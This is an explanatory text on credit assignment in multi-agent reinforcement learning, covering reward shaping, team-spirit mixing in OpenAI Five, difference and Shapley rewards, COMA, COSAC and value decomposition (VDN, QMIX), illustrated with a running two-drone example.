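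In a task without discounting, the potential must be zero when the task ends; otherwise, no later step cancels the agent's last bonus. Within that rule, the designer can choose any potential, and a useful one is an estimate of the total reward still to come. For a robot that must cross a grid, gets a reward of -1 per step, and moves successfully 80 percent of the time, Klassen's lecture uses minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor estimate slows learning but does not change which policy is best.

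### Shaping several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore study how shaping affects the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping again changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. This leaves its best response unchanged, so the equilibria don't change either, however many agents receive shaping.

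The guarantee covers which equilibria exist, but not which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that, for the usual value-based learners, shaping has the same effect as adding each situation's potential to the agent's initial Q-values. Different initial values lead an agent to explore differently, which changes what its teammates experience and learn. A team may therefore settle on a different equilibrium, whereas for a lone agent with a convergence guarantee, the initial values affect only how long it takes to find the best policy.

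Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game with two agents. The first agent decides whether the pair will play safe, for a reward of 9, or try to coordinate. If they try to coordinate, each agent picks one of two actions. Matching actions earn 10, and different actions earn -10. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is each way of matching. Mismatching is not, because the first agent could do better by playing safe. They ran each version of the game 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

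| Extra reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | Playing safe; matching in 0% |
| Bonus outside the potential-based form, paid for mismatching | Mismatching, at a cost of 10 |

The misleading potential drew the agents towards mismatching, but the bonus did not last, and they learned that trying to coordinate was a bad idea. They lost only 1 point compared with the best outcome, because the designers had made the safe option nearly as good. In a game with a poor safe option, the same mistake would lose them more points. In the last version, the agents received 30 for arriving at the mismatch and never had to give it back. After the penalty of 10, mismatching earned them 20, while matching earned 10. Both routes also earned a smaller bonus of 10.

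Whoever wrote the good potential also already knew that matching was the best outcome, which designers often don't know. Potential-based shaping keeps all the equilibria, so it cannot remove a bad one. Two drones that each earn 3 at solo sites may still get stuck there, even if they could earn 20 together at a joint site. Shaping also preserves any misalignment in the underlying reward, so under the local reward P, both drones should still go to X.

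### Mixing the team reward with the local reward

Many designers want the local term to change behaviour, at least early in training, so they give each agent a weighted mixture of team and local rewards. In the original drone example, where X is worth 10 and Y is worth 6, each drone would receive G + wP, where w is the weight on its local reward.

This bonus is not potential-based. The drones' task ends after a single choice, and the potential must then be zero, so a potential-based term would add the same amount to the reward for X and for Y. The local reward gives 4 more for X, and B keeps the extra 4.

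If A is at X, B receives 10 + 10w at X and 16 + 6w at Y, so it prefers Y when w is below 1.5 and is indifferent when w is 1.5. If A is at Y, B prefers X at any positive weight. The mixture is therefore fully factored when w is below 1.5, and above 1.5 its factoredness drops to one half, the same as for P alone.

The limit on w is the team's gain when B moves to Y, which is 6, divided by B's local loss, which is 4. This limit depends on the mission. If Y were worth only 2, the team would gain 2 and B would lose 8, so w would have to be below 0.25. A designer who sets one weight for many missions has to keep it below the lowest limit among them.

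An aligned mixture can still be harder to learn from than G. While A is learning, it doesn't always go to X, and the local term keeps adding to B's average reward there.

| Weight w | B's reward at X, with A at X | B's reward at Y, with A at X | How often A must choose X before Y has the higher average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | More than 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19 | More than 75% |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | More than 87.5% |
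| 1.5 | 25 | 25 | Never |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | Never |

At a weight of 1, B gains only 2 by making the choice that gains the team 6. If both drones choose at random 10 percent of the time, A is at X no more than 95 percent of the time, and the highest weight at which B learns to prefer Y falls from 1.5 to 1.3. The local term helps B learn that X is the more valuable site, but it makes it harder for the drones to learn to split up, which is what they most need to learn.

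### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

A designer can avoid choosing one weight by changing it during training. OpenAI did this in 2018 and 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight "team spirit" and write it as τ. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the average over its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

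rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average. Gold was worth 0.006 per unit to the hero that gained it, so 100 gold was worth 0.6, before further adjustments for game time and the enemy's rewards. With τ at 0.3, the hero that gained the gold received 0.456 and each teammate received 0.036. With τ at 0.8, the hero received 0.216 and each teammate 0.096. Until τ reaches 1, a hero still gains by taking gold that a teammate could have taken.

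Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted each action to serve the whole team (τ = 1), but they started with a lower τ to give each hero a clearer signal while it learned to fight. They raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over ten months of training. In a second, shorter run, they raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, and the new system matched the original's skill before the planned rise to 1.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 public games. A team trained on a changing mixture of individual and team rewards can therefore play extremely well, but it is unclear how much the mixture contributed, because Berner and colleagues also changed other settings during the run, often without separate tests. They do not claim that their settings were optimal.

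Team spirit aligns the agents only with the sum of their individual rewards, which may differ from the team's objective. The two drones' local rewards average 10 when both are at X and 8 when they split up, so even at τ = 1, both would go to X. OpenAI gave some rewards to all five heroes directly, including those for winning and for destroying enemy buildings, so the objective did not depend only on individual rewards.

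Most of the other terms were shaping. Berner and colleagues say they based their reward loosely on the potential-based form, but that its guarantees do not apply. One reason, shown in their table of rewards, is that a hero is rewarded for gaining gold but does not lose that reward when it spends or loses the gold. Spending the gold on items can earn the hero a little more reward. The health term is closer to the potential-based form, because a hero that loses health loses reward.

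In a smaller experiment without shaping, the reward depended only on whether the team won or lost. The team reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than with shaping and seemed to play less effectively early in each game, but it did learn to coordinate fights later on. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that shaping speeds up learning than that it improves teamwork.

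Starting with individual rewards can also do lasting harm. Suppose the two observer drones from before each have three solo sites worth 3 each, and can also go to the joint site worth 20. They share the 20 equally if both go there, and a drone alone at the joint site earns nothing. While both drones choose at random, each finds its teammate at the joint site a quarter of the time. Under its own reward, a drone averages 2.5 there and 3 at a solo site, so it learns to stay away. Under G, it would have averaged 7.25 at the joint site and 5.25 at a solo site, and would have learned to go to the joint site.

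Switching to G after the drones have settled at their solo sites is too late. If each drone chooses at random 10 percent of the time, it visits the joint site in only 2.5 percent of trials, well below the 15 percent at which visiting becomes worthwhile for the other drone. Raising team spirit later can remove a conflict of interest, but it may not undo what the agents learned under the earlier reward.

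### Learned individual rewards

More recent methods generate individual rewards during training instead of fixing them at the start. MASER, for example, derives them from records of past play and trains agents to maximise a weighted sum of individual and team values. *DIFFER* (2023) argues that this may violate the original objective, which was to maximise the team value alone. The drones had the same problem with w, but here the designer doesn't write the local term and so cannot work out the safe limit beforehand. Designers of language models also add terms to the reward for a team's outcome. According to the Avalon-M1 paper, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training reward includes a collaboration bonus and a penalty for delay.

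*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge each agent's progress. The model compares pairs of situations from one agent's point of view and picks the one that is better for the team. The method learns a scoring function for that agent from these rankings, and the agent's reward is the change in its score from one step to the next. If the language model ranks the same pair inconsistently, the two situations get closer scores and the reward for moving between them shrinks towards zero, which limits the damage from uncertain judgements.

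The prompt tells the language model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. In one test task, two agents must each press a different switch to open a door. If each waited to see which switch the other was heading for, both could wait forever. Lin and colleagues report faster learning and higher returns than existing methods in grid worlds and in the game Pistonball.

Their reward resembles potential-based shaping, except that an agent that stays still receives zero. Suppose a teammate's move lowers a waiting agent's score, and the agent then moves to restore it. The agent is rewarded for the recovery but was not penalized for the drop, so rewards and penalties no longer cancel and the original guarantee does not carry over. Learning a potential while the agents train raises another difficulty. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012)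 points out that the earlier proofs assumed a situation's potential never changes.

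## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

A local reward starts from an agent's own result and leaves out what the agent does to its teammates' results. A difference reward starts from the team's result and subtracts whatever the team would have scored anyway. For agent i it is

D = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z is the record of what every agent did, and the second term scores the same record with agent i removed. If removing an agent makes no sense in a task, the designer can replace its action with a default, such as staying at base.

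D is aligned because G(z without i) stays the same when only agent i changes its action, so D rises or falls by exactly as much as G.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, put the idea in a general form in 1999. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they call the reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived. To compute it, they set part of the record to a fixed value such as zero, which they call "clamping", and subtract the altered record's score from the original's.

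In the two-drone example, suppose A is at X. The team then scores 10 for X whether or not B goes there too, so B earns 10 − 10 = 0 at X and 16 − 10 = 6 at Y, and it moves to Y. If A is at Y, B earns 10 at X and 0 at Y. Under the local reward P, B would have earned more at X in both cases.

D removes the conflict between B's reward and the team's, but both drones can still switch sites at the same time. While A chooses at random, B averages 5 at X and 3 at Y. The gap of 2 is the same as under G, so both drones can again go to X when they choose greedily. No aligned reward made by subtracting something B can't influence from G prevents this error in the learned values, because the subtraction doesn't change which of B's actions has the higher average.

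### How subtraction removes noise

Most of what happens in a large team would have happened without any given agent. Suppose fifty other pairs of drones face the same choice at their own pairs of sites and choose at random. Each pair's score has a variance of 18, so under G the other pairs add 900 to the variance of every reward B receives. To learn which site is better, B has to compare its reward from a trial at X with its reward from a trial at Y, and the difference between them has a variance of 1,834. Under D, the other pairs' scores appear in both terms of D and cancel, which leaves a variance of 34. B would need about 54 times as many trials under G to compare the sites equally well.

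With A and B alone, there is nothing to cancel, and the variance is 34 under both G and D. The designer can still reduce it a little by choosing a different term to subtract. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, recommend subtracting the average score over the agent's possible actions, with everyone else's actions held fixed:

AU = G(z) − Σ p(a) × G(z with agent i doing a)

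where the sum runs over the agent's actions and p(a) is how often it takes action a. They call this the aristocrat utility because it compares what the agent did with what it does on average. Under mild approximations, it has the highest learnability of any reward made by subtracting from G a term that the agent cannot influence.

The table below gives B's reward under four choices. The last column is the variance of a single comparison between the sites when A and B both choose at random.

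| Reward for B | A at X, B at X | A at X, B at Y | A at Y, B at X | A at Y, B at Y | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward G | 10 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 34 |
| D, with B absent | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| D, with B at X by default | 0 | 6 | 0 | −10 | 64 |
| Aristocrat utility | −3 | 3 | 5 | −5 | 32 |

In every row, moving from X to Y raises B's reward by 6 when A is at X and lowers it by 10 when A is at Y. The choice of default therefore can't misalign the reward with G, but a bad default can make the reward noisier than G.

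Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, found that the choice of default affected the results. In one task, 100 simulated people each chose three of four music formats and were happier with formats that their friends also used. A default of using no format gave worse results than a default of using all four, probably because a person with all four formats is closer to the typical person, who has three. Subtracting that default is therefore closer to subtracting the average.

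In another task, agents had to pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with one agent choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, agents trained on the difference reward used 3.5 bins on average, while agents trained on the team reward with the same learning algorithm used 7.8. The difference-reward agents came within one bin of the best solution in 64 percent of runs, and the team-reward agents never did.

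Tumer and Wolpert tested larger teams on combining faulty measuring devices. Each agent decided whether to include its own device, and the team aimed to bring the average error of the chosen devices as close to zero as possible. With 100 agents, those trained on G struggled to learn, while those trained on the aristocrat utility did better than a greedy search. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility outperformed the search by a factor of about twenty. The difference reward with a fixed default gained little from the extra devices, improving only about as fast as random selection did, because it was still too noisy at that size despite being aligned with G.

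### Equal shares and marginal effects

Individual rewards that add up to the team's score can still mislead the agents, as they did when two drones at one site each got half its value. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives a larger example based on the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle from economics. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors scores x × e^(−x/6), which is highest with 6 visitors and falls towards zero as more agents come. The team reward is the sum of the seven nights' scores.

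If a night's x visitors split its score equally, each gets e^(−x/6), so agents do better on emptier nights. Learning then tends to spread them evenly, with 24 on each night, and the week scores about 3.1. The week would score about 13.2 with 6 agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. But equal shares give an agent on the crowded night a reason to leave, because it gets almost nothing there and would get 0.31 by joining a night with 6 visitors.

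Under the difference reward, the same agent would get −0.03 for that move, since a seventh visitor lowers the night's total. It does slightly better to stay where it is, so the good arrangement is stable. Each agent can also work out its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, whereas the team reward requires the attendance on all seven. For agents spread evenly over the week, Wolpert and Tumer's formula makes the difference reward about 23 times as learnable as the team reward. (They give the ratio as 11.)

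### When teammates react

The one-line proof assumes that agent i cannot influence the score that the record gets when agent i is removed from it. In a task with several steps, agent i often can influence that score, because its teammates respond to its actions.

Suppose a scout's flight subtracts 2 from the team's score, and the sites it finds let other drones carry out surveys that add 20, so G is 18. To compute D, the designer deletes the scout's track from the mission log and scores what is left. The surveys are still in the log, so what is left scores 20, and the scout's reward is 18 − 20 = −2. The scout would get 0 by staying at home, so training on this reward keeps it there, and the team scores 0 because it has nothing to survey.

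The subtracted term was 20 when the scout searched and 0 when it stayed at home, so it depended on the scout's action after all. D fails here in the same way as a local reward, because the scout is penalized for searching and gets no credit for the benefits.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* addresses this problem. Clamping can produce an impossible record, such as surveys of sites that nobody found. Wolpert and Tumer count this as a strength because no one has to predict how the mission would have gone without the agent. But to keep the reward aligned, the designer has to clamp the agent's whole effect set, which is everything, in any agent and at any later time, that would change if the agent acted differently. The scout's effect set includes the surveys. With those also clamped to zero, the altered record scores 0 and D becomes 18, compared with 0 for staying at home. This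 version is aligned whatever the system's dynamics, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* also states.

The designer doesn't need to know what the other drones would have done without the scout. Suppose they would have found other sites worth 5. Clamping the effect set gives the scout 18 for searching and 5 for staying at home. Simulating the mission without the scout gives it 13 and 0. With both methods, searching earns the scout 13 more than staying at home, which is what searching adds to G.

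The designer needs to know whom the scout influenced, and how. A mission log may show that a drone surveyed a site without showing whether it went there because of the scout's report. Including too much in the effect set leaves the reward aligned but makes it noisier. If the designer clamps everything every drone did, the subtracted term is a constant, and the scout's reward is as noisy as G. In a long mission, one drone's delay can hold up a second drone, which holds up a third. An effect set can therefore grow to cover most of the team, so subtraction helps least with the agents that interact most.

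Designers may have to guess an agent's effect set. In a packet-routing experiment that Wolpert and Tumer describe, each router's guessed effect set contained only its own future state. The routers had imperfect information, yet they carried significantly more traffic than idealised routers that always knew the shortest paths. The guess was good enough because a router's choices affected other routers much less than they affected itself.

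A wrong guess about which agents to group together can be worse than no learning at all. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a version of the bar problem in which each leader has two followers, and the team's score depends on the nights that all three attend. The designers chose scores that made it as harmful as possible to leave the followers out of their leader's group. Leaders that maximised their wonderful life reward then drove the team's score to its minimum. The proposed remedy is to change the groups during training, so that each agent's reward comes to cover the agents it influences.

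### Estimating what would have happened

If G is a formula applied to a log, computing D takes one extra evaluation of G per agent. Accounting for how teammates would have reacted takes much more computation, because the designer has to replay the battle. For ten agents in a battle of 200 steps, one replay for each agent's decision at each step means 2,000 extra partial runs. These replays are possible only in a simulator, because nobody can run the same real mission again.

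COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the extra runs with a learned estimate. It trains a central critic, a network that predicts the team's Q-value for a joint action, and uses the critic only during training. Each agent then receives

A = Q(z) − Σ π(a) × Q(z with agent i doing a)

where π(a) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to action a. This is the aristocrat utility with the Q-value in place of the immediate team reward. Because a Q-value covers future rewards, an accurate critic also includes the teammates' later reactions. If the scout searches half the time, searching earns it 18 − 9 = 9 and staying at home earns it −9, and nobody has to specify an effect set.

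The critic must accurately estimate the value of actions the agents did not take, including some they rarely take. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSAC* that the critic must represent values over a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. If it is wrong about the alternatives, an agent's estimated contribution can be higher for the worse action, even if the designer chose the right team reward.

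Physical robots may have neither a critic nor a view of the whole team. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, studied swarms that search for items and carry them home. The robots do not communicate, but they can sense the direction of nearby robots and measure time. They learn how to respond when they are about to collide. An earlier reward, the effectiveness index, used only the times each robot measured between its own collisions. Kaminka and Douchan found that with this reward, robots often learned to reduce their own time spent on collisions in ways that hindered other robots, which made the swarm as a whole perform worse.

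For example, a robot might lose 1 second by pushing ahead while the other robot loses 5, or lose 3 seconds by giving way while the other loses none. A robot that counts only its own lost time pushes ahead, and the pair loses 6 seconds instead of 3. If the first robot were absent, the other would lose no time, so the first robot's difference reward is −6 seconds for pushing ahead and −3 for giving way.

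Kaminka and Douchan show that the robots collect more items when they spend less total time on avoidance, and that the sum of their effectiveness indices bounds that total time. From this sum they derive each robot's marginal contribution, which they call the aligned effectiveness index. This index adds to the old reward an estimate of what would have happened without the robot. A robot can't observe this, so they use different assumptions about it to bound the reward from above and below.

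They tested approximations of the new reward in simulation and on real robots, and report that these worked. The swarms generally did best when different robots learned different responses to the same situation. But the alignment proof applies only to the exact reward, so a real swarm's alignment depends on how close its approximation is.

### Gains that need two agents

D has the same weakness as the team reward when the team can improve only if agents change their behavior together. The two observer drones each earn 3 at a solo site, or 20 together at a joint site. While A is at its solo site, B gets a difference reward of 3 for staying at its own solo site and 0 for going to the joint site. Both drones can stay at their solo sites indefinitely, and reducing the noise only helps each one learn more reliably that leaving alone lowers its reward.

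In 2016 Aida Rahmattalabi, Tumer and colleagues proposed D++, which also measures what an agent could achieve with partners it does not yet have. The designer adds n imaginary copies of the agent and divides the team's gain by n:

D++ = [G(z with n more copies of i) − G(z)] / n

The agent can receive this value when it is higher than D. If B is alone at the joint site, one imaginary partner raises G from 3 to 23, so B gets 20. At its solo site, an imaginary partner adds nothing, so B gets the ordinary difference reward of 3. B therefore goes to the joint site. Once B is there, A's ordinary difference reward is 20 for joining it and 3 for staying away, so A joins it.

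This gives up the guarantee of alignment. The imaginary copies do whatever agent i does, so the first term no longer measures the real team's score. If A has broken down at its solo site and can't leave, B still gets 20 for waiting alone at the joint site, while the team gets 3 instead of 6. The designer has to judge how likely a real partner is to come.

### Shapley credit

D compares the full team with the team minus one agent. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages an agent's contribution over every group of teammates it might have joined:

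φ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [G(S and i) − G(S)]

where S runs over all groups that leave out agent i, |S| is the size of the group and n is the size of the whole team. The weights make every order in which the agents could join the team equally likely.

Shapley values add up to the team's score, but difference rewards usually don't. If both drones are at X, each has a difference reward of 0, because the other would still cover X without it. Each has a Shapley value of 5, and the two values add up to G.

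The Shapley values add up to the team's reward, but they aren't aligned with it. For two drones, each drone's Shapley value is the average of its local reward P and its difference reward D. With A at X, B gets 5 at X and 6 at Y, so it still moves to Y, but its reward rises by only 1 while the team's rises by 6. If Y were worth 4, B would get 5 at X and 4 at Y, the same as when the drones split a site's value, and would again join A at X. This happens because the Shapley value gives B some credit for what it would add at X if A were absent, even though A is already there.

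The exact Shapley calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents. A team of 20 has more than a million possible groups, so methods named after Shapley often compute something simpler.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this idea to teams of language models with a training method called SHARP. One model with 8 billion parameters plays both the planner, which divides up a question, and the workers, which search the web or run code. Each worker's credit is the score for the final answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the score when that worker's contribution is masked. This is a difference reward with one comparison per worker. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Every agent's total reward also includes the team's score, weighted the same as its own credit, and a small term for valid tool calls.

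The designers trained SHARP on 5,975 multi-step reasoning questions from MuSiQue. It answered 50.8 percent of 200 held-out questions correctly. The strongest baseline, MATPO, which gives all the agents the same reward for the outcome, answered 47.0 percent. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6 percent, and crediting only the workers gave 48.0. With 200 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the MuSiQue result is weak evidence on its own. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.6 and MATPO 30.8, a gain of about 6 percent. The paper's headline gain of 14 percent over multi-agent systems is an average over several baselines, including one with no training.

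The counterfactuals roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. After training, 13 percent of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4 percent had negative credit, down from 5.5 percent. The remaining 83 percent or so had no effect on whether the answer was right. Some of those workers may have found nothing useful, but others may have found a fact the team also had from elsewhere. Two workers that supply the same necessary fact both get zero credit, like the two drones at X.

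One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker shows a specification gap. The team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, so the team answered that there was none. When the worker was masked, the team answered "Democratic-Republican", which the scoring counted as correct. The worker received negative credit for a more accurate answer because a difference reward measures an agent's effect on the team's score, even when the scoring is wrong.

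### Credit along a chain of agents

Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC for teams whose members act one after another and can see what earlier members did. An agent's credit, which they call the sequential aristocrat utility, is the team reward expected after its action minus the team reward expected just before. Both expected rewards are averages over what the later agents are likely to do.

The method fits a simple model to the team rewards in a batch of trials, usually with one term for each agent's action. It then samples what the later agents would do after each possible action and scores the samples with the fitted model. This requires no further runs of the task and no critic network. If the scout searches half the time, the penalty for searching gives that action a direct credit of −1 relative to the scout's average. The surveys that follow add an indirect credit of +10, for a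 total of 9, the same as an accurate COMA critic would give.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on artificial one-round tasks in which they could calculate each agent's true credit. They measured regret, which is how far the reward during training fell short of the best possible reward.

| Method | Regret with 2 agents | Regret with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward (MA-GRPO) | 0.116 | 0.125 |
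| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Real replays of later agents (C3) | 0.244 | 0.273 |

With two agents, the shared team reward did slightly better than COSAC, which fits the drone example, where there was almost no noise to remove. COSAC pulled ahead as the team grew. C3 reruns the later agents and scores the actual result, so each update uses more scored trials. Every method had the same budget of scored trials, so C3 made fewer updates.

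Another test, directly relevant to the scout, varied how strongly later agents' choices depended on earlier ones. With no systematic link, removing the indirect credit did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. The full method did better when the dependence was strong, and its lead widened as the dependence grew.

The fitted model can also miss interactions. In one game, two agents each picked a number, and the team won if both numbers were odd or both were even. A sum of separate terms cannot represent this rule, and COSAC did worse than the shared reward, with a regret of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084. The number of such terms grows quickly if larger groups matter too, so the designer again needs some idea of which agents interact.

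The language-model tests were small. In one, four agents, each with 0.6 billion parameters, answered ten science questions in turn. When the team was rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC's average reward over training was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the shared reward. When the reward depended on how many individual agents were correct, COSAC still learned slightly faster, but agents trained with the shared reward finished slightly higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for COSAC.

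In the other test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short Python programs together. COSAC reduced regret by 61 percent compared with the shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81 percent of the gain. Without that task, the reduction was 24 percent. Across all ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, worse on four and tied on two. The two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so on these programs better credit assignment mostly affected how quickly the teams learned.

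## Learning to divide the team's value: VDN and QMIX

To compute a difference reward, a designer or a trained critic has to estimate what the team would have scored without a given agent. Value decomposition doesn't need this estimate. Every agent receives the team reward G, and the algorithm learns a set of Q-values for each agent that together predict the team's Q-value. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, using only its own Q-values.

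This approach keeps the reward aligned with the team's objective, and the designer doesn't have to choose a default action or work out which agents influence which. The agents don't need to communicate once deployed. Learning all the agents' values together can also remove much of the noise that teammates add to a shared score.

Suppose each of 100 drones chooses at random between two actions, one that adds 1 to the team's score and one that adds nothing. A drone that learns alone compares the team's average score after each of its own actions, and the other 99 drones' choices add noise to that comparison. After 400 trials, its estimate of its own effect has a standard error of about 0.5. Modeling the team's score as a sum with one term per drone accounts for all the drones' choices at once. The sum has 101 unknowns, a starting level and one effect for each drone, so 101 sufficiently varied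 trials are enough to find every effect exactly.

### The individual-global-max condition

Separate choices are useful only if they combine into a good joint action. Write Q_tot for the team's learned Q-value, u for the joint action, and τ for what the agents have observed and done so far. Value decomposition requires that

argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ))

where argmax means the action with the highest value. Kyunghwan Son and colleagues named this the individual-global-max condition, or IGM, in 2019. When it holds, agents that choose separately pick the same joint action as a central controller that maximises Q_tot.

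The condition also makes training computationally feasible. The learning target includes the highest Q-value available in the next situation. With ten agents and seven actions each, finding that value by brute force means comparing more than 280 million joint actions. Under IGM, the algorithm finds each agent's best action separately, which means comparing 70 values in total.

IGM requires the agents' choices to agree with the learned Q_tot, which may differ from the team's true Q-value, so a team can satisfy the condition and still choose badly.

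### VDN: a sum

Value decomposition networks, or VDN, use the simplest combination that satisfies IGM:

Q_tot(τ, u) = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)

If each agent maximises its own term, the sum is as large as it can be. Training adjusts the agents' networks to reduce the squared error

L = Σ (y − Q_tot(τ, u))², with y = r + γ max Q_tot(τ′, u′)

where the sum runs over a batch of stored steps, r is the team reward, γ is the discount factor, and τ′ and u′ belong to the next step. The algorithm computes the maximum with an older copy of the networks, which it refreshes from time to time, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

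Suppose drones A and B each have a Q-value of 7 for site X. If both go there, the predicted total is 14, but the team gets 10. The task ends there, so the target y is 10 and the error is −4. The update lowers both drones' values for X by the same amount, because each counts equally in the sum. This step doesn't identify which drone should have gone elsewhere. The drones' values come to differ only over many trials, as the algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the combinations of actions it has seen.

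Sunehag and colleagues developed VDN partly in response to the lazy agent problem. They tested it on pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent saw only a five-by-five patch of squares, and found that it did much better than independent learners or a single central learner.

### QMIX: a mixing network

A sum is more restrictive than IGM requires. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which they had first published in 2018. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the total:

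∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This property is called monotonicity, and it guarantees IGM. If every agent takes its highest-valued action, switching any agent to another action cannot raise that agent's Q-value, so it cannot raise the total.

Training works as follows.

1. Each agent's network takes its latest observation and its own last action, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a Q-value for each action.
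2. The algorithm stores complete episodes and later draws a batch of them.
3. For each stored step, the Q-values of the actions the agents took go into a mixing network, which outputs Q_tot.
4. Further networks, called hypernetworks, read the global state and set the weights of the mixing network. Taking absolute values keeps these weights non-negative. The mixing network's constant terms can be negative.
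5. The algorithm calculates the same squared error as VDN and uses it to adjust the hypernetworks and the agents' networks together.

The global state affects the total only through the mixing network's weights and constant terms. If the state were fed into the network alongside the Q-values, the non-negative weights would force the total to rise with every number in the state, including the enemy's health. The mixing network is not needed after training.

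Rashid and colleagues compare the two methods on a two-step game. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two reward tables will apply in the second. The first table gives the team 7 whatever the agents do. The second gives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN's best additive fit to the second table gives a value of only 6.5 when both agents choose B, so agent 1 chooses the first table and the team gets 7. QMIX represents the second table accurately, so the team gets 8. Agents trained with VDN would still have chosen correctly within the second table, where 6.5 is the highest value, but underestimating that value led agent 1 to choose the wrong table.

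Averaged over 14 StarCraft maps, QMIX had the highest median win rate, and at its best point in training it led on eight of them. Independent Q-learning and COMA did poorly on four of the five easiest maps. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX needed both the global state and a nonlinear mixing network to do well consistently. These results made QMIX a standard point of comparison, although later tests showed that agents trained with better-tuned PPO could often match it without dividing the team's value.

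### Fitting the two drones

Site X is worth 10 and site Y is worth 6, so a split is worth 16. Suppose the drones try all four joint actions equally often, and training finds the VDN and QMIX fits with the smallest squared error.

| Joint action | True G | Best additive fit (VDN) | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at X | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| A at X, B at Y | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| A at Y, B at X | 16 | 12 | 14 |
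| Both at Y | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total squared error | 0 | 64 | 24 |

The additive fit comes from averages. The team averages 13 when a given drone is at X and 12 overall, so the fit for both drones at X is 13 + 13 − 12 = 14. The team averages 11 when that drone is at Y, so each drone's value for X is 2 higher than its value for Y, the same gap that independent learners find. In a one-step task where the drones explore independently, VDN always ranks each drone's actions as an independent learner would.

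The monotonic fit is more accurate but leads to the same choice. If both drones rank X above Y, the fitted value of both at X must be at least as high as that of either split. The fit with the smallest squared error under this constraint gives all three outcomes their average, 14. If A instead ranks X higher and B ranks Y higher, the fit can give that split its true value of 16. But it must then give the opposite split, also worth 16, the lowest value in the table, which raises the squared error to about 51.

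Three joint actions tie at a fitted total of 14, but each drone's own Q-value is higher for X than for Y. If one drone moves from Y to X while the other stays at Y, the fitted total rises from 6 to 14, which is possible in a monotonic fit only if the moving drone's Q-value is higher for X. Both drones therefore go to X, and the team gets 10 instead of 16.

The outcome is the same as under the local reward P, but here the cause is an error in the learned values, since G is higher when the drones split up than when both are at X. An engineer can distinguish this error from reward misalignment by comparing predictions with results. Under P, the predicted reward for each drone is 10, which is what it receives, whereas here the predicted team reward is 14 and the team receives 10.

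(The monotonic fit describes an idealised QMIX. A real mixing network can represent only some monotonic functions, and training may not find the best fit.)

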